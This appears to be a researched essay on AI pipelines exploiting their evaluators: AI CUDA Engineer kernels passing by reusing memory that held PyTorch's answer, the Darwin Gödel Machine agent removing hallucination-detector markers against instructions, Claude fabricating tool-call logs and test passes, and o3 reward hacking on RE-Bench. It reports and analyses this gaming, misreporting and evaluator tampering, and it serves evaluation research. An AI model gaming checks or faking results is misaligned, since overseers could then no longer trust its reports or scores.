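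This leak belongs with the incomplete tests, because the evaluator checked the predictions but not what information the network had access to when it made them. The paper doesn't establish whether the leak was intentional. The mistake is easy to make when changing how a network processes text, and people make it too. The pipeline also sometimes changed the loss function, the formula for a network's error, and then compared the result with a baseline calculated using the old formula. Both faults can make a useless idea look like a discovery, while the extended time limit could do so only indirectly.

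### Later accounts

Sakana does not appear to have answered nostalgebraist's questions in public. The closest thing to a reply is in Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection, which quotes the AI Scientist team repeating the claim that the system modified and launched "its own execution script". But the caption to the screenshots places the relaunching call in the experiment script, as the 2024 paper did.

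The team also now says the code ran in "a controlled sandbox", but in 2024 they wrote that the AI Scientist had "minimal direct sandboxing". The instructions published with the code, *The AI Scientist*, fit the older description better. They warn that the software runs code written by a language model, which may start new processes or use dangerous packages, and they leave users to set up a container. The 2024 wording is probably more accurate, since the team wrote it at the time and used it to explain what had gone wrong.

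In March 2026 the journal Nature published a longer account of the project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It reports the same limit of 7,200 seconds per experiment for the original pipeline. Neither the main text nor the methods section mentions the relaunched script or the edited timer. Most of the limitations it discusses are scientific, such as undeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations.

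The article also describes a newer version of the pipeline that writes its first experiment without a template. This version does use selection. It runs several experiments in parallel, each for at most an hour, and arranges them in a tree. When an experiment fails, the pipeline may try to debug it. Otherwise, a language model picks a promising experiment to develop further, based partly on its measured performance.

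A time limit has more influence on the results in a pipeline like this. If an experiment ran past its one-hour limit and scored better because it trained longer, the pipeline could choose it as the starting point for later experiments.

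## The AI CUDA Engineer and the reused memory

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, six months after the AI Scientist. The pipeline rewrote PyTorch operations as kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within a day, people on Twitter found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than PyTorch. It had passed its test by returning an answer that PyTorch had just computed.

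### How the pipeline worked

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, ran the pipeline on all 250 KernelBench tasks. It has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the network's weights as explicit inputs.
2. A model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives the wrong output, the model gets a summary of the error and tries again.
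3. Several models propose faster versions of the kernel. The evaluator tests and times them, and the pipeline puts some of those that pass into later prompts.
4. The pipeline stores working kernels in an archive. When a model starts on a new task, it gets kernels from similar tasks as examples.

Selection happens mainly in the third stage. In each round, a group of models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) generates four new kernels. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. This order is meant to help the models identify what made each kernel faster than the one before and make further changes of the same kind. The pipeline tried 40 kernels per operation, and Lange and colleagues estimate that a finished kernel costs $15 in model fees and takes under two hours to produce.

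The pipeline found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x over all 250. A few kernels were much faster. The one for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 57 times as fast as PyTorch, and those for two longer operations built around 3D convolutions were each about 84 times as fast. These figures come from the revised report, which Sakana issued after the flaw came to light.

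Sakana also released 30,615 of the pipeline's kernels, 17,481 of which had passed the correctness test, so anyone with a suitable GPU could check them.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

Allocating new GPU memory is slow, so PyTorch reuses old memory where it can. When a program has finished with an array, PyTorch keeps the memory and reuses it for the next request of a similar size, without erasing the old contents first. The function `torch.empty` allocates an array this way and doesn't set any of its values.

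Most CUDA kernels start by calling `torch.empty` to get space for their output. This is normally harmless because the kernel then overwrites every entry. A kernel that doesn't will return whatever was already in that memory, which may be the right answer if the reference program has just run.

In simplified form:

In the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluation, PyTorch first computed the correct answer on the GPU, saved a copy in main memory, and released the GPU's copy. The candidate code then requested output space with `torch.empty`, which doesn't clear memory, and received the memory just released. Its kernel wrote little or nothing there, so the output could still hold PyTorch's answer and match the saved copy.

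torch.allclose(out.cpu(), expected)  # 4. The old answer is still there: True
```

If the task is to double each number in a list and the input is 1, 2, 3, PyTorch computes 2, 4, 6, and the evaluator saves a copy. The candidate kernel then receives the memory that still contains 2, 4, 6 and returns it unchanged. The evaluator compares this output with its saved copy, finds that they match and accepts the kernel.

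The same thing can happen when the evaluator keeps the reference's final output in GPU memory, if an intermediate array also contained the right answer. For example, a reference program might multiply two matrices that have only zeros above the diagonal, then set everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product already has zeros there, so the second step changes nothing. When PyTorch releases the intermediate product's memory, that memory contains the finished answer.

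Testing more random inputs doesn't help, because the reference runs first on each one and leaves the correct answer in memory for the candidate to copy. The comparison then correctly finds a match, and the timer correctly records that the candidate finished almost at once.

Running the candidate program first exposes the exploit, because there is no answer in memory yet for the candidate to return.

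### What outsiders found

The kernel passed when it ran after PyTorch but failed when it ran before, which exposed the exploit. Lange and colleagues credit the Twitter user main_horse with helping to test the kernels and identify the exploit.

The kernel's claimed speedup was 150x. Once it had to compute its own answer, it was about three times slower than PyTorch, so the evaluator had overstated its speed by a factor of about 450.

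METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* described the same flaw on 14 February, six days before Sakana's announcement. METR had built its own kernel-writing agent, which made up to 300 attempts at each problem and was more likely to build on the faster ones. Its staff looked through the solutions and found one that was "way too fast". They concluded that `torch.empty` had probably given it the memory of the reference solution, and removed that solution from the results. They also removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, the GPU's separate job queues, because their timer couldn't measure these reliably. After these removals, the highest speedup on any problem was 30x.

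Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported at launch that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because of a similar problem, in which the pipeline reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Sakana therefore knew that its kernels could copy answers, but it had not blocked every way of doing so.

A speedup of 150x over PyTorch was a reason to check the result more closely. Specialists wrote PyTorch's kernels for common operations, and a general matrix multiplication leaves little room for improvement. Lange and colleagues say that such kernels were hard for the pipeline to beat. The pipeline also collected data on how each passing kernel used the GPU's memory. A kernel that returns a matrix of 16 million numbers but writes almost none of them should stand out in that data.

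### Accident and selection

Sakana's revised report puts the word "cheat" in quotation marks. The evidence that any model set out to cheat is thin.

According to the report, the models' inputs in stage 3 included earlier kernels, data from profiling tools and general advice, such as changing the size of the blocks in which the GPU does its work. Nothing the report lists would have revealed how the evaluator handled memory or that the reference ran first, so a model could have exploited the flaw deliberately only by guessing that it existed.

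An ordinary programming mistake could have produced a perfect score in this evaluator. A CUDA kernel runs as thousands of parallel threads, each of which usually computes a few entries of the output. If the code starts too few threads, or a badly written condition makes some of them stop early, part of the output stays unwritten. In a normal program, this produces garbage and someone fixes the mistake.

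Selecting the fastest kernel makes such accidents matter much more. Suppose one kernel in 100 has such a mistake and passes anyway. The chance of getting at least one in 40 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Such a kernel will almost certainly be the fastest of the 40, since it skips most of the work, and the pipeline will report it as the best result for that operation. It can also become the last example in the list, which the prompt presents as the one to improve on, and it could reach the prompts for other tasks through the archive.

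A model that saw a nearly empty kernel at the end of the list might have worked out why it was fast and imitated it on purpose. Only the full sequence of prompts and replies could show whether this happened, and Sakana's report doesn't trace how any of these kernels came about.

### Sakana's correction

Sakana published a statement within days, and Halfacree added it to his article on 24 February. The company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had made the evaluator more robust and would revise its paper. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

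In the revised report, "a number of cases" became "a small percentage of cases". Neither version gives a count.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later gave the newspaper Nikkei Asia a new estimate. He said preliminary results put the improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a summary of the article on the news aggregator Techmeme, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That corresponds to speedups of 1.1x to 2x.

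This is a large drop from 100x, but it barely affects the medians in Sakana's report, 1.34x and 1.52x, which both fall inside Ha's range. A few absurdly high scores hardly move a median. The 10-to-100-times claim came from the top of the list, where an exploited evaluator distorts the results most.

Some of the coverage got details wrong. Techmeme's headline described the pipeline as speeding up "training", but Lange and colleagues worked only on inference, which means running existing networks. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, compared the system to someone marking their own homework. In this case the evaluator did the marking as usual, and the kernel submitted the reference answers as its own. Clark's comparison would better fit a candidate that replaced the comparison routine. Even Sakana's phrase about avoiding the correctness check is a little misleading,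 because the check ran and the numbers it compared were the same.

The released kernels are still in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper from March 2026, calls the collection the only large public archive of its kind with results on the same type of GPU. For each of 59 problems, the paper's researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct and had a language model check the code for signs of gaming. For the kernels that passed, they used Sakana's reported speedups without rerunning the kernels. Reading the code should catch a kernel that plainly returns a constant, but it is less likely to catch one that reuses memory, because its code can look like an honest attempt with a small bug.

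### Tests that a constant can pass

Fixing the memory flaw left a second problem in the benchmark. Some of its tasks had the same correct output for every input the evaluator could generate.

METR gives `relu(x-2)` as an example. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. A kernel that outputs zeros without reading x will pass, although the right answer for an input of 5 is 3.

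METR's other example is `mean(softmax(x))`, whose result depends only on the number of inputs. Softmax turns 1, 2 and 3 into about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which average one third, and the inputs 10, 0 and −4 give the same mean.

Both constant kernels pass the evaluator's tests, but only the zero kernel is wrong. It passes because the test is incomplete, and an input above 2 would expose the error. The softmax kernel is correct for every input, but its task is pointless, so its speed doesn't measure how well a model writes kernels.

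METR dealt with both by removing tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, hardly changed with the random seed, or were nearly uniform. It fixed some other tasks by varying the network's weights. METR reported removing 45 of the 250 tasks and warned that some of the remaining ones were probably flawed as well.

In their revised report, Lange and colleagues cite METR's filtering but keep all 250 tasks so that their results are comparable with those of KernelBench's designers. They say they checked their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for trivial or exploitative code.

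### From 3.13x to 1.49x

Sakana did its own filtering later that year. In a September paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) went back to the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and found an average speedup of 3.13x. It fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated. Sakana AI now shows this paper's abstract at the web address of the February announcement.

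Both averages come from a run Sakana did for the September paper, using a newer pipeline and newer models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each round, this pipeline requested eight kernels, used language models to screen them, and ran the four most promising on the GPU. The averages measure the effect of flawed tasks on the new pipeline, not how much the reused memory had inflated the old one's scores, so 1.49x is not a corrected version of the February results.

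The September filter was much stricter than METR's. It excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2. Four of its five criteria resemble METR's and test for outputs that are too small, too uniform or too little affected by the inputs. For the fifth, which is new, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each task and judged whether the PyTorch reference was inefficient or did redundant work.

The fifth criterion, a slow reference, was the only reason for excluding 62 of the 88 tasks. The excluded tasks include a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, which is a normal neural network layer. Level 2 is supposed to reward fusing such steps into one kernel. The filter may therefore have removed some legitimate speedups along with the false ones, so the drop from 3.13x to 1.49x is an unreliable measure of how much exploitation there was.

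The averages are also sensitive to a few extreme scores. Lange and colleagues show two kernels as examples of cheating, with speedups of 123.6x and 51.2x. If 3.13x is a simple average over 200 tasks that includes both, they account for 28% of the total. METR used the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root. With 200 tasks, a single score of 123.6x raises a geometric mean by only about 2.4%.

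The September list also undermines the February report. The revised February report highlights three tasks with optimised speedups above 50x, and all three are on it:

| Task | Speedup after translation (stage 2) | Speedup after optimisation (stage 3) | Complaint in the September paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 39.6x | 56.8x | Slow reference |
| 3D convolution, group normalisation, mean | 112.5x | 84.7x | Output hardly varies |
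| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, addition, softmax, tanh | 59.2x | 84.0x | Output hardly varies, slow reference |

The second task also has a constant answer. Group normalisation shifts the values in each group so that their mean is zero. With PyTorch's starting settings, the mean of the whole output is also zero, whatever the convolution produced, so a kernel could skip the convolution and return zeros.

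All three speedups were already very large after translation, when the prompts called only for a working kernel and didn't mention speed, so selection for speed can't have produced them. A model that simplifies the mathematics while translating will arrive at a constant even if it isn't searching for one.

The second task's fall from 112.5x to 84.7x is also strange, since a search that starts with a fast kernel and keeps the best one shouldn't end with a slower one. One possible reason is measurement noise. When a kernel does almost nothing, most of the measured time is the overhead of starting it, so a tiny change in that overhead changes the speedup a lot.

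The 123.6x kernel from the September paper belongs to the third task in the table. The task averages the convolution's output over all channels, leaving one number at each position, and then applies softmax across the channels. Softmax divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. With only one number z, the result is eᶻ/eᶻ, which is always 1. The remaining steps turn this 1 into another constant.

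The kernel's code contains all the loops needed for the convolution and computes the mean. After a comment that softmax of a single value is always 1.0, the code uses 1.0 and ignores everything it has computed. Compilers usually remove calculations whose results are never used, which would explain how a kernel with a full convolution in its source code could run so fast.

Lange and colleagues count this as cheating because the kernel hardcodes a value. But the kernel gives the right output for every input, and a human expert asked to speed up the same program should notice the same thing. The mistake was in the task, whose author presumably didn't mean to apply softmax to one number.

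The September paper introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, to replace the flawed tasks. It tests each kernel with several input configurations and several ways of setting the initial weights, so a constant that is right for one set-up should fail on another. It also uses more than one timing method and includes backward passes (the calculations used to train a network), which KernelBench leaves out. On robust-kbench, the pipeline's best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and gains on backward passes were smaller.

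The pipeline tested correctness on several configurations but optimised speed on just one. When Lange and colleagues tried the finished kernels on new input shapes, two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a larger block from the ResNet image classifier kept it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab separately made its own repairs to KernelBench.

### Is beating a slow baseline cheating?

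The 51.2x kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on the line from top left to bottom right, so it can be stored as a short list. Multiplying by it simply scales each row of the other matrix. With 2 and 3 on the diagonal:

[2 0; 0 3] × [1 4; 5 6] = [2 8; 15 18]

The first row is doubled and the second is tripled.

KernelBench's reference builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs a complete matrix multiplication. For 4096-by-4096 matrices, scaling the rows directly takes about 17 million operations instead of 137 billion, or 8,192 times fewer. The actual speedup is far smaller because both versions still have to move the matrices in and out of memory.

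The AI-written kernel reads both inputs, does the multiplications needed to scale the rows, and writes the result. Lange and colleagues present it as one of two kernels that "cheat", but their complaint is about the reference, which they say "does not utilize efficient broadcasting" (broadcasting is PyTorch's built-in way of applying one number to a whole row).

Their label has some justification. Anyone who knows PyTorch could write the fast version in one line, without a custom kernel, and the kernel might be no faster than that line. A reader who sees "51x faster than PyTorch" will assume that the pipeline wrote faster code than Nvidia's and PyTorch's engineers, when it only avoided a poor choice in a benchmark file.

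But in that case, only the reader of the headline is misled. The evaluator timed the kernel correctly, and someone whose program contained the slow version would get a 51x speedup by switching. Real programs do contain code like this, and finding it is useful. The kernel counts as evaluator exploitation only if the designers meant "faster than well-written PyTorch", which KernelBench's scoring never required. It seems more accurate to say that the speedup is real but was measured against a weak baseline.

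METR listed KernelBench's naive PyTorch code as a limitation that makes the benchmark easier, but did not treat it as a reason to remove tasks. This lets readers see the resulting speedups and discount them. Removing the tasks, as Sakana did, gives a more meaningful average but groups legitimate kernels with bogus ones.

Comparing against `torch.compile`, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, would not have solved the problem. In February, the diagonal-matrix kernel was 58 times as fast as the compiled reference, a slightly larger speedup than it had over the uncompiled one. The compiler evidently didn't replace the full multiplication with the short one, so someone has to write a better reference by hand, or at least notice that one is needed.

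The printed kernel does have a fault, but the September paper doesn't mention it, and it is unrelated to the kernel's speed. The kernel handles columns in blocks of 128. If the columns don't fill the last block, some threads have no column to work on and should write nothing, but the code makes them write a zero. Rows sit one after another in memory, so in a matrix with 100 columns, the 28 surplus zeros land at the start of the next row and can overwrite correct values there. With 4096 columns, the blocks fit exactly and the bug has no effect.

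*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying what a correct kernel must do, treats the whole Sakana episode as a failure to test input shapes that the pipeline hadn't seen. Testing a few such shapes would catch this bug. It would not catch the kernel with the reused memory, because the reference would run first on the new shape and leave its answer in the memory that the kernel reuses. It would also miss the softmax kernel, which is right for every shape.

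Bugs that appear only outside the tested cases seem to be common in machine-written kernels. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 kernels that a public system's own harness had accepted as correct. The audit tried new input shapes and checked whether repeated runs gave the same result and how the kernels handled infinities and invalid numbers. It found that 39.5% were broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. The usual test, which uses a few random inputs of one shape, accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter test rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter test accepted.

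## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the deleted tool-use markers

In May 2025, three months after the AI CUDA Engineer, Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia described a pipeline whose candidates were whole coding agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test searched for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026.

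### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries each change and measures the result instead. It therefore has no protection against a change that raises its score without improving the program.

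Like STOP, the DGM leaves the language model unchanged and edits only the program around it, including the prompts, the tools and the order of steps. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each iteration, the pipeline picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A model reads the logs of the parent's past coding tasks and proposes one improvement, and the parent writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts some coding tasks and gets a score. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. Agents with high scores and few children are the most likely to become parents, but any agent in the archive can be picked.

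After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%.

An agent can change the code that records its own tool calls, though not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The marker experiment depended on the tool-call records.

### Made-up test results

The agents in these SWE-bench runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When its input grew very long and contained the records of all its earlier tool calls, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text instead of making one, then made up the result.

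Zhang and colleagues give an example from a task on Django, a Python framework for building websites. Claude wrote a command for running some of Django's tests, followed by a report that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but no tests had run. Claude also wrote that the speed was expected because the tests only imitated the database program.

Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, gives these fake logs as an example of the DGM having "hacked its reward function". That description doesn't fit, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the agent's finished code, so a fake log can't turn a failure into a pass.

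If anything, the fake logs should lower the score. Sakana AI explains that the logs became part of the model's context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests. An agent that does this will probably stop looking for bugs. The research paper classes the fake logs as hallucination and the deleted markers as "objective hacking".

False entries in a log can also affect later agents, because the pipeline uses the logs to decide what to change next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack through these logs, in which the attacker gets the agent to write insecure code during a benchmark so that the logs lead the DGM to build a tool that produces more of it.

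### How the detector worked

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the DGM could fix its own hallucinations by replacing its usual coding score with a new one. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It got one point if its log contained no made-up tool calls, and a second if it had also used a tool in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

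The second point is presumably meant to rule out an agent that never tries to use a tool. Such an agent might never make up a tool call, but it would be useless.

To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. Claude had no reason to write these markers itself, so if one appeared in Claude's own text, Claude had probably imitated the record of a tool call without calling the tool.

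| What happens | Marker in Claude's own text? | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude uses a tool, and the agent's code logs the call with markers | No | No made-up call |
| Claude makes up a call and copies the markers from earlier records | Yes | Made-up call |
| Claude makes up a call after an edit has removed the markers from the log | No | No made-up call |

The detector therefore works only if Claude has seen the markers and copies them. Once the agent's code stops writing them, Claude has nothing to copy, so the detector finds none and awards the first point, however many tool calls Claude makes up.

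The evaluator was vulnerable because the agent could edit the code that wrote the markers. If a program the agent couldn't edit had recorded the tool calls separately, the evaluator could have compared that record with Claude's text. A simpler fix would have been to fail any log with no markers, since an agent can hardly repair a code repository without using a tool.

### Nodes 96 and 114

Zhang and colleagues report one run of 150 iterations, in which each agent is a numbered node in a family tree. They single out node 96, which had the second-highest score (1.67), and node 114, which had a perfect 2.0.

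The agents leading to node 96 first improved the logging of tool calls, which made fake ones easier to recognise. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from Claude's text when the tool had not run. Deleting the call can stop the agent from relying on made-up results later, though it doesn't stop Claude from making them up.

Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without objective hacking. That seems right, although the fix also removes the text where the detector would have found a marker. Unlike node 114, which removed only the markers that would have exposed the fake record, node 96 removed the record itself.

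An average of 1.67 over three tasks is 5 points out of 6. If each point was all or nothing, node 96 earned both points on two tasks and only the first point on the third. In that case, the detector found no made-up calls on any of the tasks, and node 96 lost the one point because Claude used no tool in one call. The gap between 1.67 and 2.0 would then have nothing to do with how often the two agents made things up.

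Three tasks are also very few. An agent that hallucinated on 30% of tasks, independently, would get through all three without a made-up call about 34% of the time, so in a run of 150 iterations a few agents could do well by luck. Zhang and colleagues thought three tasks were enough because an agent that hallucinates on one task is likely to do so on others, which is reasonable for an agent that hallucinates most of the time.

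Node 114 was two modifications away from the first agent. Before the second modification, the agent's code logged the tool's name, input and result after each tool call as three separate entries, each with its own marker. The new code put all three items into a single entry with ordinary field names. The comment above it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". The edit made a similar change to the record of Claude's reply after a tool had run.

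The agent therefore still logged every real tool call, but without the markers. A person could have read the new log as easily as the old one.

Zhang and colleagues say node 114 did not solve the underlying problem. They don't report how many tool calls Claude made up with the new code, so there is no corrected score to compare with the 2.0.

They also don't explain how node 114 earned its second point on each task. Removing the markers explains the first point, but the second was for real tool use. The evaluator may have awarded it because of a common programming error. In Python, a check that every item in a list meets some condition succeeds if the list is empty. If the evaluator looked for tool calls by their markers and found none, the check could have passed.

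The developers found the problem themselves, which Sakana AI says was possible because the DGM keeps a traceable record of every change. For node 114, they had two modifications to read. The other safeguards, a sandbox and strict time limits, could not have prevented the edit, because the agent had permission to change that code.

### Sabotage or tidying up?

Sakana AI's caption to the code change describes the agent as "sabotaging the hallucination detection function". The best evidence for sabotage is that the agent had explicit instructions to leave the markers alone. It clearly didn't delete them by accident, since its comment names them as what it was replacing. The AI Scientist's timer edit is a weaker case, because no known instruction prohibited it.

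In other respects, the edit looks like ordinary programming, unlike GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which contained a branch that made sense only as a response to the test. Grouping related items into one log entry is a normal way to tidy up code. Deleting the markers would have been enough to disable them, but the edit also saved the same information in a new form. The logging code was also a natural place to work on this problem, and node 96's legitimate line of agents had started there too.

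The new format would have been a reasonable thing to try. If Claude made up tool calls by imitating the markers in its context, taking them away might have given it less to imitate. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the markers didn't solve the problem.

The model may also have read the instruction too narrowly. The paper describes it as an instruction "not to change the special tokens", and the printed edit stops the agent from using the markers without changing their definitions. A careful reader would have realised that unused markers are useless, but models often follow an instruction's wording and miss its purpose.

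Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, so the model could not read that the evaluator searched Claude's text for markers. It could still have guessed this, because the aim was to reduce made-up tool calls and an instruction to leave certain markers alone suggests that something depends on them. Hiding the functions therefore makes deliberate sabotage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

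Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions, though they give no rates. This suggests that in some runs the models used what they learned from the checking code. If they had deleted the markers only through careless tidying, seeing what the markers were for should have made them break the detector less often.

Even so, the agents may not have understood this as cheating. A model that can see a function returning a score from 0 to 2 may think its task is to make the function return 2. If the agents had permission to edit the checking code, they might also have been more likely to edit it by mistake when it was visible.

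As with the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, selection could have turned a careless mistake into the top result. If one rewrite in 100 dropped the markers for an innocent reason, a run of 150 rewrites would have about a 78% chance of including at least one that did so. Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the DGM's developers, write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole".

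Only one agent came between the first agent and node 114, so selection had little opportunity to build a small exploit into a larger one.

The most likely explanation for node 114 is that the model knowingly replaced the markers, probably to improve the logging, and either ignored the instruction or misread it. Because the detector was then broken, the evaluator recorded the problem as completely solved. "Sabotage" accurately describes what happened to the detector, but the evidence that the model intended it is weak. A deliberate attempt to raise the score is more plausible in the runs where the checking functions were visible.

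Researchers could test this by putting the same markers and instruction into a run that scores only coding ability. Tidying would be enough to explain node 114 if agents dropped the markers just as often in that run, but not if they mostly dropped them when the markers affected their score.

The released data may also contain direct evidence. The page that hosts the code, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the language models' output from the paper's experiments, which might include what the model wrote before it made the edit. The page also warns users that generated code could behave destructively because of limits in "model capability or alignment", and node 114 could be an example of either.

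### How Sakana described the results

Sakana AI is open about the deleted markers, but its account is less precise than the paper's. It says the DGM removed them "in some cases" and provided real solutions "in many instances". The paper documents only node 114 as a case of removal and singles out node 96 as a case of a real solution.

The company writes that its reviews of the changes "show modifications focused solely on improving coding capabilities", but a few paragraphs later it describes the deleted markers. The quoted statement may refer only to the main experiments. The paper makes a weaker claim, that the changes were "primarily" about coding, and adds that the researchers had found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

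The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench came from a separate run, in which the benchmark's own tests judged the agents' code, so the deleted markers are not a reason to doubt it. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The run had not used Polyglot, so an exploit specific to SWE-bench would not explain that gain. The best agent also did better than the first when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models.

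### Later self-improving agents

Several later systems build on the DGM or use a similar loop. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, change how the pipeline chooses parents. Instead of looking only at an agent's own score, they pool its results with those of all its descendants and calculate the share of tasks passed:

pooled score = passes / (passes + failures).

They introduced this rule because a high-scoring agent can have unproductive descendants. It should also help with lucky scores, since an agent that did well on three tasks by chance would soon have descendants that did worse. It would not help much with an exploit like node 114's, because the descendants would inherit the log without markers, pass the same broken check, and make their ancestor look even better.

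In the DGM, a fixed procedure produces the instructions for each improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe agents that can rewrite that procedure as well. The researchers kept the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed in the main experiments, but they also tried letting the system improve the rule.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), a later study by an outside group, used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for tampering in the code changes from both systems' released runs. The model flagged tampering in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents' iterations. In the DGM, 30% of the findings concerned code that records versions, results or decisions, the same general kind of code as node 114's log.

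Those percentages are much higher than anything the developers reported, but they don't measure how often the agents exploited their evaluators. Wang, Zhang and Shao count a change as tampering if it breaks one of seven obligations, such as keeping complete records or attributing a result to the right source, regardless of the model's intention or any effect on the score. An edit that accidentally dropped a field from a log could count, even if no evaluator used that field. The audit also covers only the main runs from the original papers, not side experiments like the one with the markers.

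To test the auditor, the researchers planted pairs of edits in real code changes, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. The auditor found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a real change contained ten harmless edits, each with that chance of a false alarm, the auditor would wrongly flag 48% of such changes. The true figure is probably lower, because the planted edits were harder to judge than most ordinary ones. Even so, false alarms could account for a good part of the 63.1%.

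More worryingly, the audit showed that the DGM's final best agents still carried an average of 3.5 findings from their ancestors, and those from Hyperagents carried 5.2. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Someone still has to look for bad changes, even though an archive makes them easy to trace.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI. It rewrites an agent for machine-learning research and other programming tasks. The agent sees one set of scores while it works on a task. To decide whether to keep a rewrite, AIDE² uses a second set, from data that the agent never sees. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

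During this run, AIDE² repaired a faulty evaluator. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a small patch that keeps the other cases running. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the opposite of exploitation, and they are probably right, because the repaired script measures the work better.

But the repair could also have raised the agent's score, since a solution that failed one case would no longer lose credit for the rest. Selection would then have favoured the repair for the same reason it favoured node 114. The patch also shows that hiding an evaluator's results does not protect the evaluator from being changed, since the agent's code could affect a script whose scores the agent never saw.

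Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They measured the speedup of each kernel run alone, then checked how much of it remained when the kernel ran inside a program that trained a whole neural network. By this test, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, or from about 21 to 12 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed by hand.

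These are small numbers from one line of agents, and Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is a reminder, in every code-writing prompt from the final agent, that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer more general solutions.

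## Agents given machine-learning research tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² produced many agents and kept the ones that scored well. Single agents given a task and left to work for hours have also exploited their evaluators. Such an agent writes code, runs it, checks its score and decides what to try next, so no outside program has to choose between candidates. These agents often write out their plans, which makes it easier to tell whether an exploit was deliberate.

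The best-known examples come from METR's June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Most involve OpenAI's o3 model.

### How often o3 tried to cheat

METR tested o3 on two collections of tasks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training script faster. HCAST contains software tasks, many of which are graded pass or fail.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, which puts it above 30%. The RE-Bench cases came from three of the tasks, and on one task o3 ended up cheating in every run. METR suggests that this was because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

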